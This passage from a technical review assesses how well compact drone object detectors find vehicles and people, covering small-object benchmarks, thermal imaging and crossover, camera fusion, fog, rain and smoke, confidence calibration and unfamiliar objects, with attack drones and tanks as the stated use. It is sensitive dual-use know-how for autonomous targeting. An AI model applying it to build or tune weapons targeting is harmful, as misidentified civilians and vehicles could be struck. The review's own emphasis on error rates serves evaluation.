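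The scores behind these averages differ widely between classes. The unmodified YOLOv10n scored 73.0% on cars, which dominate the training images, but 46.0% on buses, 33.5% on pedestrians, 28.4% on trucks and 9.2% on bicycles. Averaged over classes, its precision was 43% and its recall 32%, so in an average class more than half of its detections were wrong and it missed about two thirds of the objects. Restricting the task to vehicles did not help much, as YOLOv10n scored 30.9% on UAVDT, a set of traffic videos with only cars, buses and trucks.

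Ye and Kyrkou measured how much more energy larger models use. On a Jetson Orin NX limited to 10 watts, the nano version of YOLO11 scored 37.6% on VisDrone at 44 frames a second, the small version 41.6% at 25, and the medium version 46.3% at 12. The medium version used nearly four times as much energy per frame as the nano. A drone flying at 100 km/h travels 2.4 m between the medium model's results. That update rate may be acceptable for searching a field but is slow for steering in the last second before impact.

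YOLO11n scores 32.2% in one paper and 37.6% in another on the same validation images, presumably because the training or test settings differed. This gap is larger than most of the improvements from new designs, so readers can safely compare scores only within a paper. Moving to still larger models adds a few points. *EFSI-DETR* (2026) lists a transformer for drone images that scores 48.8% with 20 million parameters and 51.1% with 42 million.

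### Higher resolution, tiling and extra frames

Shrinking the image less is the surest way to find more small objects. Becker and colleagues trained YOLOv10s, one size up from nano, at several input widths. They also tested tiling, which cuts the image into overlapping pieces, runs the detector on each and merges the boxes. The table gives the stricter AP (IoU from 0.50 to 0.95), first on the validation images and then on test images that they used only once.

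| Input | AP, validation | AP, test | AP on objects under 16 pixels, validation | Megapixels processed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 pixels | 22.9% | 21.8% | 6.9% | 0.25 | 4.8 ms |
| 1,280 pixels | 33.7% | 30.3% | 14.9% | 0.94 | 6.3 ms |
| 2,048 pixels | 38.5% | 33.5% | 19.5% | 2.36 | 10.7 ms |
| 1,280 pixels plus tiles | 35.0% | 30.7% | 18.5% | 9.12 | 49.9 ms |

Raising the resolution from 640 to 2,048 pixels increased AP by more than half and nearly tripled it for the smallest objects. Higher resolution also used computing power more efficiently than a bigger network did. YOLOv10s at 2,048 pixels beat the medium YOLOv10 at 1,280 by 1.7 points on the validation images, with slightly less computation.

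The times in the table come from an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card with capacity to spare, so they are not realistic for a drone. The wider image has more than nine times as many pixels as the 640-pixel one. If processing time on a small computer grew in proportion, a model that runs at 32 frames a second at 640 pixels would run at about three on the wider image.

Tiling took almost five times as long as the single pass at 2,048 pixels and was less accurate. Earlier studies had reported large gains from tiling because they compared it with a single pass at low resolution. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) saves time by tiling only regions that probably hold an object. Tiling does help with aerial images several thousand pixels wide, which were too large for the memory available for training at full resolution. On these images, Becker and colleagues gained 4.3 to 5.6 points of AP at 0.5 with a better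 method of merging, but used about five times the computation. That is more practical for an analyst on the ground searching reconnaissance images than for a drone in flight.

Detectors can also use motion across video frames to find small objects. Corsel (2023), in *Exploiting Temporal Context for Tiny Object Detection*, used several frames to find moving objects smaller than 4 by 4 pixels. Van Leeuwen and colleagues built on this method by replacing the input's red, green and blue channels with greyscale frames from three different moments, which requires no extra computation in the network. mAP rose from 0.583 to 0.839 at their lenient 1% overlap threshold.

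That gain would be hard to repeat on an attack drone. The videos came from stationary cameras, and the model detected objects without classifying them. It used frames from about half a second before and after each moment, so its answer arrives about half a second late, and a drone at 100 km/h covers 14 m in that time. A tank parked under trees would give the model no movement to detect, and the model often did slightly worse than a single-frame model on objects that stood still. It also did not reliably find people near moving vegetation.

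On a moving drone, the software must separate the target's motion from the camera's. Wang and Zhang align each frame with earlier ones and highlight whatever has still moved. On VisDrone's videos, this method raised YOLOv8n's AP at 0.5 from 22.8% to 25.8% and cut its speed on the Orin Nano from 41 to 37 frames a second. The next larger YOLOv8 was both less accurate and slower, at 24.9% and 28 frames a second. Scores varied by more than a point between training runs, so the true gain could be smaller or larger. The alignment treats the ground as flat and becomes less accurate when a drone flies low among trees and buildings. Extra frames seem to help weak models most. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), which did not use drone footage, extra frames brought a compact model close to its full-size relative but barely improved the larger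 one.

### From a benchmark score to a mission

A developer can use these scores to choose between models or to decide whether spare computing power should go to a bigger network or a sharper image. The recall curve also gives a rough range beyond which a compact model will miss most targets. However, a commander would need information missing from the benchmarks to convert AP into a chance of success or error on a mission.

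A model with a higher average precision (AP) can still find fewer objects at the confidence threshold the drone will use. Wang and Zhang's improved detector had a higher AP than the original, but at a threshold of 0.4 it found 28,051 objects, compared with 28,280 for the original.

Precision also depends on how many targets the drone flies over. VisDrone's pictures contain 40 or more labelled objects on average. Suppose a detector finds half of all objects and raises one false alarm per picture. In a street with 40 objects, it would report 20 real ones and one false one, a precision of 95%. Over fields with one truck per picture, the same detector would find one truck for every two false alarms, a precision of 33%.

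Single-image scores can also understate how well a model would perform in use. As a drone approaches, the target looks larger, and a truck that the model misses at 400 m may be obvious at 150 m. Getting closer helps less with persistent errors, such as missing a vehicle that stays hidden under a net throughout the approach.

Liezenga and colleagues say that what counts as "reasonable performance" in a military operation is an open question and depends heavily on context. A detector with many false alarms may still save time for an operator who checks every detection, but on a drone that attacks without approval, each false alarm could lead to a strike on the wrong object. To measure that risk, testers would have to fix the threshold in advance, fly complete searches over ground with few targets and many civilian objects, and count the wrong selections per flight.

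## Experiments with thermal cameras at night and through smoke

A colour camera records little in the dark, so a drone that must find targets at night needs a thermal one. Public thermal images from drones are scarcer than colour ones, and the main collections show civilian traffic and pedestrians.

### Thermal datasets from drones

*HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides thermal images of schools, car parks, roads and playgrounds. Two larger sets pair each thermal image with a colour image of the same scene. *Drone-based RGB-Infrared Cross-Modality Vehicle Detection via Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) introduced the first, DroneVehicle, which covers city traffic. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (Chen, Bin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, ATR-UMOD, which includes villages, more kinds of weather and greater heights. The images in HIT-UAV and ATR-UMOD are 640 by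 512 pixels.

| Dataset | Size | Flying height | Labelled classes | Hours and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-UAV | 2,898 thermal images | 60–130 m | People, cars, bicycles, other vehicles | Day and night, no rain |
| DroneVehicle | 28,439 pairs | 80, 100 and 120 m | Cars, trucks, buses, vans, freight cars | Morning, afternoon and night |
| ATR-UMOD | 13,353 pairs | 80–300 m | 11 vehicle types, including excavators and tanker trucks | Dawn to night, all seasons, including rain, snow and fog |

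None of the three has a class for military vehicles. *YOLOatr* (2025) cites a target-recognition dataset that military researchers have used, from DSIAC, an American defence information centre. *The MONET dataset* (2023) at least uses images taken by a drone over the countryside.

HIT-UAV and ATR-UMOD record details such as height, camera angle and date, but not the temperature of the targets or the ground. Researchers can therefore only guess from the time of day which images were taken near thermal crossover, when a target and its background look equally warm.

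### Scores by day and by night

Compact models have had particular trouble detecting people. In Suo and colleagues' original tests, the full YOLOv4 model scored an AP of 90% on people and its "tiny" version scored 17%. The full model correctly found 2,370 people in the test images, while the tiny one found 214. The gap was much smaller for cars, with APs of 93% and 84%.

Newer designs do better on small computers. *MQCODet* (2026) combines colour and thermal images and scored 54.7% on a set of drone images of tiny pedestrians. It processed 30.6 image pairs a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. The test images differ from HIT-UAV's, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

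*HyperUAV* (Liang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a fused model with only 3.2 million parameters on vehicles. The table compares its AP scores at an IoU of 0.5 with those of single-camera detectors. Both single-camera scores in each row come from the same detector.

| Dataset | Colour only | Thermal only | Both (HyperUAV-N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle | 59.0% | 70.8% | 82.9% |
| ESCVehicle | 39.3% | 24.3% | 54.4% |
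| ATR-UMOD | 50.7% | 52.5% | 66.4% |

Thermal images gave the better result on DroneVehicle but the worse one on ESCVehicle, so neither camera is better everywhere. ESCVehicle has about 10,700 image pairs and also covers day, night and bad weather. Some of the gain in the last column comes from HyperUAV's design, which is newer than those of the single-camera detectors.

Thermal and colour images gave nearly equal overall scores on ATR-UMOD, but the results differed widely between classes. The compact YOLOv5s scored 66% on cars with thermal images and 46% with colour. On tanker trucks it scored 83% with thermal images and 18% with colour, but on excavators it scored only 12% with thermal images and 48% with colour.

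Even with a thermal camera, models scored lower at night. Chen and colleagues' fused model scored 66.3% in the afternoon, 58.9% in the morning and 41.7% at night. A larger version of HyperUAV scored 64.7% in sunshine and 44.8% at night. The night images may also show harder places or different vehicles, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. Suo and colleagues observe that objects stand out better in thermal images at night, when the ground is cooler. Their file names label each image as day or night, but they published only combined scores. Separate day and night scores for a compact model that uses only thermal images are hard to find.

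### Detection through thermal crossover

Few experiments measure how crossover affects a detector, and the closest one tested detection of drones in the air, not vehicles on the ground. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) used the CST Anti-UAV video set, which marks frames where a drone and its background look about equally warm. The paper's main model missed 38% of the drones in unmarked frames and 65% in marked ones. Smaller models also missed a larger share in marked frames.

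The frames labelled as crossover contain more than half of the drones in the set. Real crossover lasts from seconds to perhaps an hour, so the label probably covers low contrast of every kind. The background also has a strong effect on detection. The model missed 12% of drones in scenes over water and 68% in urban scenes, and Lenhard and colleagues could not fully separate such effects from crossover. The 27-point difference is good evidence that low thermal contrast makes detection harder, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would miss a tank at dusk.

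For *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods*, Gallagher and Oughton (2022) flew a drone over a motorway in Virginia. At noon, their thermal model found only about half as many cars as their colour model in some frames. Just after sunset, it found about a third of the cars. They attribute the noon result to the thermal camera's low resolution and to thermal crossover with the warm asphalt, and say the crossover was still strong after sunset. But they appear to have trained the models on daytime images only, which could also explain the misses after sunset.

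They also filmed a car park early one morning, when the air was 2°C. The thermal model mostly found cars whose sunlit sides faced the camera. Whether a drone finds a parked vehicle may therefore depend on the direction it approaches from, even if air and ground temperatures stay the same.

Time of day can affect the detection of people too. Doull, Chalmers and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones*, filmed five volunteers in Tanzanian woodland at 07:00 and 19:15 over seven days. Human analysts found fewer volunteers at dusk, when rocks and trees were still warm. Detection software found 73% of the people in the thermal images, with no significant difference between dawn and dusk.

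Season can matter as much as time of day. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) tested landmine detectors on combined colour and thermal images from drones. Average scores ranged from 29.3% at noon in May to 50.8% on January afternoons. Plant growth and light may account for part of the difference, because the detectors also used colour.

To test crossover directly, testers would keep the vehicles and the camera fixed and let only the temperature change. They would attach thermometers to armour, doors and soil, film around the clock in several seasons, and plot recall and false alarms against the measured temperature difference.

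### Changing the camera

Thermal detectors can also fail when nothing in the scene has changed. A thermal sensor typically records 12 to 16 bits per pixel, and the camera compresses this range into 256 levels, often with a new scale for every frame. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, the contrast shifted abruptly and the model lost a drone that was still visible.

They also compared two cameras that had filmed the same flights. On images from an InfraTec camera, a model trained on that camera scored 69.0% at a lenient IoU limit of 0.25, while a model trained on images from a FLIR camera scored 45.9%. On the FLIR images, the model trained on InfraTec images scored only about one point lower than the one trained on FLIR images. The cameras differed in viewpoint and field of view as well as in processing, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. But the results suggest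 that old error rates may not apply when a drone maker switches to another thermal camera.

### Seeing through smoke

*SmokeSeer* (2025) describes a method that uses colour and thermal images to reconstruct scenes hidden by smoke. It relies on long-wave thermal cameras, which can see through most smoke. Smoke very close to the flames can still block their view, because it is hot enough to glow in the thermal image and can look like a heat source. A burning vehicle might therefore hide an intact one beside it.

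A clear image does not guarantee a correct detection, and error rates for smoke are harder to find. In *Real-time Human Detection in Fire Scenarios using Infrared and Thermal Imaging Fusion*, Truong, Do and Le (2023) built a system that combines several cameras to find people in smoke-filled fire scenes, using a network light enough to run in real time. The nearest comparable figures are for bad weather. Gallagher and Oughton cite a ground-based test in those conditions in which a thermal model scored 97.9% on people and a colour model 19.6%.

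That gap is only a rough guide to what a drone would gain in smoke, because the camera stood on the ground and because fog and rain affect infrared differently from smoke. Results from wood smoke would also overstate performance in military smoke made to block infrared.

### How colour and thermal images are combined

A fused system carries both cameras side by side. The software pairs frames taken at the same moment, then stretches and crops one image so that its pixels line up with the other's. It can combine them at three points:

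- Early fusion stacks the two images, so that heat becomes a fourth channel beside red, green and blue.
- Mid-level fusion passes each image through its own network and merges the resulting features before the detector draws any boxes.
- Late fusion runs two complete detectors and merges their boxes.

Chen et al. and Liang et al. both use mid-level fusion. The merging step should give more weight to whichever camera is more useful at the time, since a colour image at night may be mostly noise. Chen et al.'s model estimates the conditions from the images and gives each feature channel two weights, one per camera, that add up to one. It scored 63.1% on ATR-UMOD, compared with 58.4% for a two-camera model without this weighting.

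Adding a second camera does not always improve detection. Five of the nine fused detectors in that comparison scored below YOLOv5s with thermal images alone. Several of the five use older network designs, and the second camera could not make up for that disadvantage.

Fusion also depends on good alignment. If the thermal frame comes 20 milliseconds after the colour frame while the drone is turning at 60 degrees a second, the two pictures are 1.2 degrees apart. For a 640-pixel camera with a 40-degree view, that is 19 pixels, about the length of a tank at 300 m. The tank's heat would fall on the empty ground beside it in the colour image. *Graph-based Semantic Calibration Network for Unaligned UAV RGBT Image Semantic Segmentation* (2026) states that no single correction to the whole picture can remove the errors caused by vibration and the distance between the lenses.

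Even published datasets contain alignment errors. According to *Cross-modal Offset-guided Dynamic Alignment and Fusion for Weakly Aligned UAV Object Detection* (2025), about 35% of the boxes in DroneVehicle are noticeably misaligned, mostly by up to 15 pixels. Misalignment affects small targets most. In *AVID* (2026), a set of images of distant birds and drones, the estimated shift was larger than a typical target in 16% of the 264 image pairs checked.

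Liang and colleagues measured the effect of misalignment on 3,243 DroneVehicle image pairs whose colour and thermal labels matched poorly. An ordinary two-camera model scored 80.9% on the full test set but 76.7% on these pairs. HyperUAV, which compares each point in one image with several nearby points in the other, fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. Correcting for misalignment can also reduce accuracy. *AlignFreeNet* (2025) reports that a method designed for severe misalignment did worse when the images were only slightly misaligned.

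A network that looks for agreement between the two cameras may suppress a target that only one of them shows. Gallagher and Oughton used a simpler method that blended the images in equal parts. After sunset, their fused model was almost five times as likely as the thermal model to detect cars seen from the side, but the thermal model did better on cars seen from the front or back.

Kim and An (2025), in *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, train a thermal model to imitate the internal features of a model trained on colour images. After training, it needs only a thermal camera, which saves a small drone the weight and calibration of a second camera. However, the model has no other input to use when thermal contrast disappears.

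### False alarms and identity

Many harmless things are as warm as a person or a vehicle. *Evaluating Thermal Infrared Drone Flight Parameters on Spider Monkey Detection* notes that leaves and branches in strong sunshine can reach temperatures similar to those of mammals. In Doull and colleagues' test, the software raised 1,059 false alarms in about 980 thermal images, with many more of them in rocky scenes than elsewhere. Human analysts raised 168 in the same images. In 420 colour images, the software raised only 33 false alarms but found just 14% of the people.

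Vehicle detectors make similar mistakes. After sunset, some of Gallagher and Oughton's models marked trees beside the motorway as cars. From a height of 76 m, their fused model repeatedly marked square cooling units on a shop roof as cars, an error that neither single-camera model made.

A model trained mostly on military vehicles with running engines might learn to treat heat as a sign of a military target. It could then correctly detect a civilian car that has just parked as a warm vehicle, but misclassify it as military. The drone datasets described here do not record whether engines were warm, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen.

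A dead body can be warm, so heat does not prove that a target is alive. *Drone-Based Thermal Imaging in the Detection of Wildlife Carcasses and Disease Management* reports that drones found dead wild boar by their heat, which came mainly from masses of maggots.

A thermal image usually has fewer pixels than a colour one and only one brightness value per pixel. Paint, uniforms, armbands and written markings appear only if they differ from their surroundings in temperature or in how well they emit heat. Suo and colleagues describe this as a privacy benefit, because people in HIT-UAV appear as white blocks without visible clothing or faces. Their annotators needed a separate label for objects they could not classify, including some that may have been people.

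Thermal images can still help to tell types of vehicle apart, as the scores for tanker trucks show. These experiments did not test whether a model can identify who owns a vehicle or whether a person is a soldier. HIT-UAV gives every person the same label, so even a perfect score on it would show only that a model can find people.

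## Visible-light experiments in fog, rain, snow, dust and smoke

Researchers test colour-camera detectors in bad weather in two ways. In simulation experiments, they add artificial fog, rain or snow to labelled clear-weather images and run the same detector on every version. Only the weather changes, so the drop in the detector's score measures the weather's effect. In field experiments, they photograph real bad weather, but they rarely have a clear-weather image of the same scene for comparison.

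Most drone studies simulate these conditions. According to *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a set of urban drone images, flying in heavy rain or dense fog is so impractical that real images are largely missing from the literature. Two earlier benchmarks, *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), artificially degrade clear aerial images, the second at five levels of severity.

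### How simulated fog works

Researchers usually simulate fog by computing each pixel's brightness as I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is the pixel's brightness in the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of light that gets through. As in real fog, t follows the exponential law t = exp(−βd), where d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows and β sets the fog's density. Suppose a truck has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the field behind it has a brightness of 0.4. With t = 0.3 and A = 0.8, these values become 0.62 and 0.68, so the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06.

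A photograph does not record distances, so a second neural network estimates the distance at every pixel to produce a depth map. Errors in the map cause errors in the simulated fog. If the network places a truck closer to the camera than the ground beside it, the truck gets thinner fog and stands out more than it would in reality.

Comparing fog severity values between studies can also mislead. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) uses β values from 0.4 to 3.6, while a well-known set of foggy street scenes uses 0.005 to 0.02. The paper measures distance on a relative scale and the street scenes measure it in metres, so the β values do not show which fog is thicker.

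### Fog

The most finely graded results come from ground cameras looking for drones in the sky. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a mid-sized YOLO model at ten fog levels. The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 for a model trained on clear images and for one trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The second column, calculated from the paper's fog formula, shows how much contrast remains at the centre of a 1,920-pixel frame.

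| Fog (β) | Contrast left at centre | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 37.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.07 | 4.7% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| 0.10 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 36.5% |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 9.3% |

Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes in light to moderate fog, but even their lightest level leaves as little contrast at the centre of the image as 280 m of real fog with 500 m visibility. At the heaviest level, black and white at the centre differ by less than one of the image's 256 brightness levels, so no detector could succeed there. Their fog formula uses no depth map and treats the centre of every picture as the farthest point, which leaves the corners almost clear and puts the thickest fog where most of the targets are. With evenly spread fog, the model trained on clear images scored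 49.2% at the lightest level and 11.4% at the heaviest.

The harm came from lost contrast. At β = 0.07, recall had fallen from 92% to 38%, but the remaining detection boxes fitted their targets about equally well at every fog level. Pouladi and colleagues also found that fog lowered recall much more than precision in three sizes of YOLO11. Both studies mostly show drones against sky or other simple backgrounds. When a drone looks down, its detector has more to confuse with a target. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) examined real images in which dense fog blurred vehicles and background structures until detectors mistook one for the other.

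*HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest test from a drone's viewpoint, with 11,000 artificially hazed images and 600 taken in real fog. The best detector scored 52.0% on the simulated test images and 38.7% on the real ones. YOLOX, a smaller model with 9 million parameters, scored 42.3% and 35.4%. The paper gives no scores for the clear originals, so these figures do not show how much the haze reduced accuracy. The real images also differ in resolution, and the real test set has only 142 trucks and 179 buses.

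Real fog barely affected detection in a test with cameras on cars. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime streets and tested them on real images of bad weather. The compact YOLOv8n scored 60.2% in clear weather and 60.8% in fog. Distance probably explains much of the difference from the simulated results. In fog with 500 m visibility, a car 30 m ahead keeps 79% of its contrast, while a truck 300 m from a drone keeps 10%.

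### Rain and snow

Rain and snow reduced detection accuracy more in the same test. The table shows YOLOv8n's AP at an IoU of 0.5, with night for comparison. Mahin and colleagues sorted the images by type of weather but not by severity.

| Condition | All classes | Cars | People | Trucks | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60.2% | 77.6% | 53.2% | 56.4% | 53.7% |
| Fog | 60.8% | 77.4% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 65.6% |
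| Rain | 42.5% | 72.1% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Snow | 46.1% | 78.8% | 48.4% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Night | 25.6% | 56.2% | 31.1% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to size, shape and lighting, but the losses also follow the number of training examples. The training images contained about 140,000 cars, 17,000 people, 7,000 trucks and 2,700 buses, and in rain, in snow and at night the relative losses were smallest for cars and largest for buses. If the shortage of examples is the cause, a military model trained on few images of a particular launcher could stop recognising it before other targets as the weather worsens. But the clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, so different streets and bus designs may account for part of the loss. Some counts are also very small, with 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night.

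Falling rain covers parts of a target with streaks and blurs the rest. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated torrential rain cut a YOLOv5 model's AP at 0.5 from 95.6% to 47.9%. In *Investigation of UAV Detection in Images with Complex Backgrounds and Rainy Artifacts* (2023), rain made a detector miss some drones and give others low confidence scores.

A drop on the lens causes a different problem because it hides or distorts the same part of the picture in frame after frame, so a tracker cannot rely on it clearing in later frames. *UAV-Rain1k* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added drops modelled in 3D software to drone images, but to test methods of removing them rather than to measure detection.

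Snow settles on targets and the ground as well as filling the air. In a scene with fog and snow from the real drone images in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, every method missed the buses because snow on the vehicles made them look unlike anything in the training data. Simulated snowfall does not reproduce this snow cover. *CF-YOLO* (2022) introduced 2,100 real street images graded by how much snow covers each object, and the *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (2023) contains snowy scenes captured by a drone.

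*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), another study of drone detection, found that simulated snow did the most harm, followed by fog and then rain. Rain and fog together did less harm than rain alone, so the ranking probably reflects how strong the researchers made each effect.

### Dust and smoke

Few experiments have covered dust. *RB-Dust* (2023) includes 45 ground-level pictures, all with the same background, of a person standing 10, 20 or 30 m away in conditions from clear air to dust that hides the whole body. *DAWN* (2020) has about 1,000 road images, including a sand category.

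In a military smoke test described in *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth*, Narayanan, Hu and colleagues (2022) used US Army generators to cover a test range with oil smoke. They flew a drone 15 to 50 m above civilian vehicles and mannequins while laser instruments measured how much light passed through the smoke, which ranged from 100% to less than 1%. On 119 smoky images, four detectors scored between 49.9% and 69.3% on vehicles at an IoU of 0.5. The weakest, another version of YOLOX, often mistook small black-and-white measuring boards for vehicles.

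The smoke was patchy and lay mostly near the corners of the pictures. Patchy smoke can hide one vehicle completely and leave the one next to it clear, so the average contrast of the whole scene is a poor guide to how visible either vehicle is. Narayanan and colleagues did not publish scores by smoke density or for the same scenes without smoke, so the smoke's effect on the scores is unknown.

### Training on degraded images

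The most reliable remedy is to train the detector on images of bad weather. In the test with ten fog levels, mixed training lowered the score by 5.2 points in clear air and raised it most, by 32 points, at β = 0.09. Mixed training adds no delay in flight because the network stays the same size. Pouladi and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from including any foggy images at all, and that results differed less between training sets that were 30% and 100% foggy.

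These gains may be smaller in real weather, because each study simulated fog the same way for training and testing. In *HazyDet*, one detector's score on real fog rose from 25.6% to 35.6% when it was trained first on simulated haze and then on 400 real foggy images. Its score on simulated haze did not change.

### Restoring the image first

The alternative is to remove the haze from each frame with a second program. Feng and colleagues tested nine such programs with a detector, Faster R-CNN, trained only on clear drone images. The table shows three of them. Similarity to the clear original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match.

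| Method | Similarity to clear original | AP, simulated haze | AP, real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | – | 39.5% | 21.5% |
| C2PNet | 21.3 | 42.9% | 22.4% |
| DCP | 17.0 | 44.0% | 20.6% |
| RIDCP | 16.2 | 44.8% | 24.2% |
| Detector trained on haze, no restoration | – | 48.7% | 33.4% |

C2PNet's output matched the clear originals most closely, but it raised the score on real fog by less than one point. DCP raised the score on simulated haze but lowered it on real fog. Restoration can sharpen a picture while altering the faint edges that the detector relies on, which matters more for small targets because they have few edges. The haze-trained detector beat all nine programs, though its training for the last column also included real fog.

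Restoration brought larger gains in the Army's smoke images, where the best method raised Faster R-CNN's score from 55.3% to 73.1%. Narayanan and colleagues had also restored the training images, so the detector had learned what restored images look like. Even so, five of the seven restoration methods lowered YOLOX's score.

Pouladi and colleagues tracked drones in video and scored the results as 1 minus the number of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups per true target. In one sequence with moderate fog, restoration raised the score of a nano model trained on clear images from 0.27 to 0.99. In the thickest fog, restoration lowered the scores of a model trained on foggy images from 0.58 to 0.11 and a larger model trained on clear images from 0 to −0.58. Misses alone cannot push the score below zero, so restoration had introduced false alarms or mix-ups where the larger model had previously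 reported almost nothing.

Figures are lacking for the delay that restoration adds on small processors. Feng and colleagues timed their detectors on a desktop graphics card, and Pouladi and colleagues leave timing on small computers to future work. If restoration took as long as detection, a model that runs at 32 frames a second would drop to 16, and a drone flying at 100 km/h would travel 1.7 m between results.

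### Adapting during flight

A detector can also keep learning in use. It typically labels incoming frames itself, then trains on the labels with high confidence scores. Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *FogTTA* that their version improves detection on foggy roads in real time. However, the model can train on its own mistakes. The review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that if scores become unreliable in the new conditions, confident wrong labels multiply false alarms.

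*Tempora* (2026) points out that tests of adaptation usually withhold the next images until the model has finished learning from the last ones, whereas a drone's camera keeps capturing new ones. Large models are slow even before adaptation. One detector in *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) took 213 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, in which time a drone flying at 100 km/h would travel 6 m.

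### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A drone can hold back in bad weather only if it can tell that its answers have become unreliable. If confidence scores fall along with accuracy, a fixed confidence threshold will reject some of the unreliable answers. Mahin and colleagues found that whether the scores fall this way depends on the detector. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. YOLOv8n's was 1.6 points in clear weather and no higher in fog, rain, snow or darkness. Faster R-CNN's rose from 20 points to 28 in rain, and the transformer DETR's rose from 44 to 58 at night.

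The YOLO result may be too favourable. Detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero. Almost all of these are wrong, so their calibration error is small, and including them would lower the average however poorly calibrated the confident boxes are. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites research showing that common tests measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of boxes. When that research used only the boxes a working system would report, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. Results for image classifiers are also less favourable. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose steadily with the severity of image damage for every method tested.

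Low confidence scores mostly lead to missed targets. In simulated fog with β = 0.09 or higher, Levy Birkental and colleagues' model, which was trained on clear images, made no confident correct detections. As the fog thickened, a growing share of the boxes it reported were wrong, so the confidence threshold did not remove all the wrong boxes.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that raw confidence was the best indicator of a degraded image among the signals taken from a detector's output. But confidence scores exist only when the detector produces boxes, and it can produce none for both an empty field in clear air and a field full of trucks in thick fog. To tell these apart, the drone needs a separate check of the image itself, such as its overall contrast.

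### Limits of the two designs

Simulated weather alters the camera images but not the drone's flight, and it usually leaves out gusts, wet lenses, snow on roofs and reflections from wet roads. *FlyAwareV2* notes that no formula can reproduce rain or night, because both depend on the light sources and materials in each scene. Its own night test images are daytime images altered to look like night.

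With real images, by contrast, researchers seldom know how dense the fog, rain or smoke was, or which scenes they failed to capture. *DAWN* collected pictures by entering phrases such as "nasty winter weather" into search engines, which favours weather striking enough to photograph. Annotators can also label only the targets they can see. If fog hides a truck from them, the detector's failure to find it does not count as a miss, and measured recall comes out too high. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this problem for images from a ground robot by using each object's known position to calculate where it should appear. But they had only two laser instruments for the whole range, so they could not tell how much smoke lay between the camera and a particular vehicle.

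## Experiments with objects the model was never trained on

Even in clear air, a detector makes mistakes on kinds of objects that its training images did not include. Suppose a developer trains a model on three classes (tank, truck and car) and the drone flies over a tractor. The network computes a raw output for each class. A common last step, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each output and divides each result by the sum of all three.

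| | Tank | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| e to that power | 2.7 | 54.6 | 1.6 |
| Score | 4.6% | 92.6% | 2.8% |

Softmax scores always add up to 100% across the known classes, so they cannot show that an object belongs to none of them. The 92.6% means only that the tractor looks much more like a truck than like a tank or a car. A real truck that produced raw outputs of 7.0, 10.0 and 6.5 would get the same scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs.

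YOLO models commonly score each class separately, so all three scores can be low. Detectors also learn to ignore any part of a training image that has no labelled object. A drone may therefore fly over the tractor without reporting it. But if the training images contained no tractors, the model has not learned that large wheels and a cab can belong to something other than a truck, so it may report the tractor as a truck.

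### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network gives almost any input a score close to 100% if the input is scaled up enough. In these networks, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw output is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There the raw outputs change at constant but different rates, so the leading class's margin grows without limit and a confidence threshold cannot catch the input. In the tractor example, doubling the gaps between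 the outputs raises the truck score from 92.6% to 99.7%.

Pixel values in camera images have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its top score averaged 95% on new photographs of those classes. The top score still averaged 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise.

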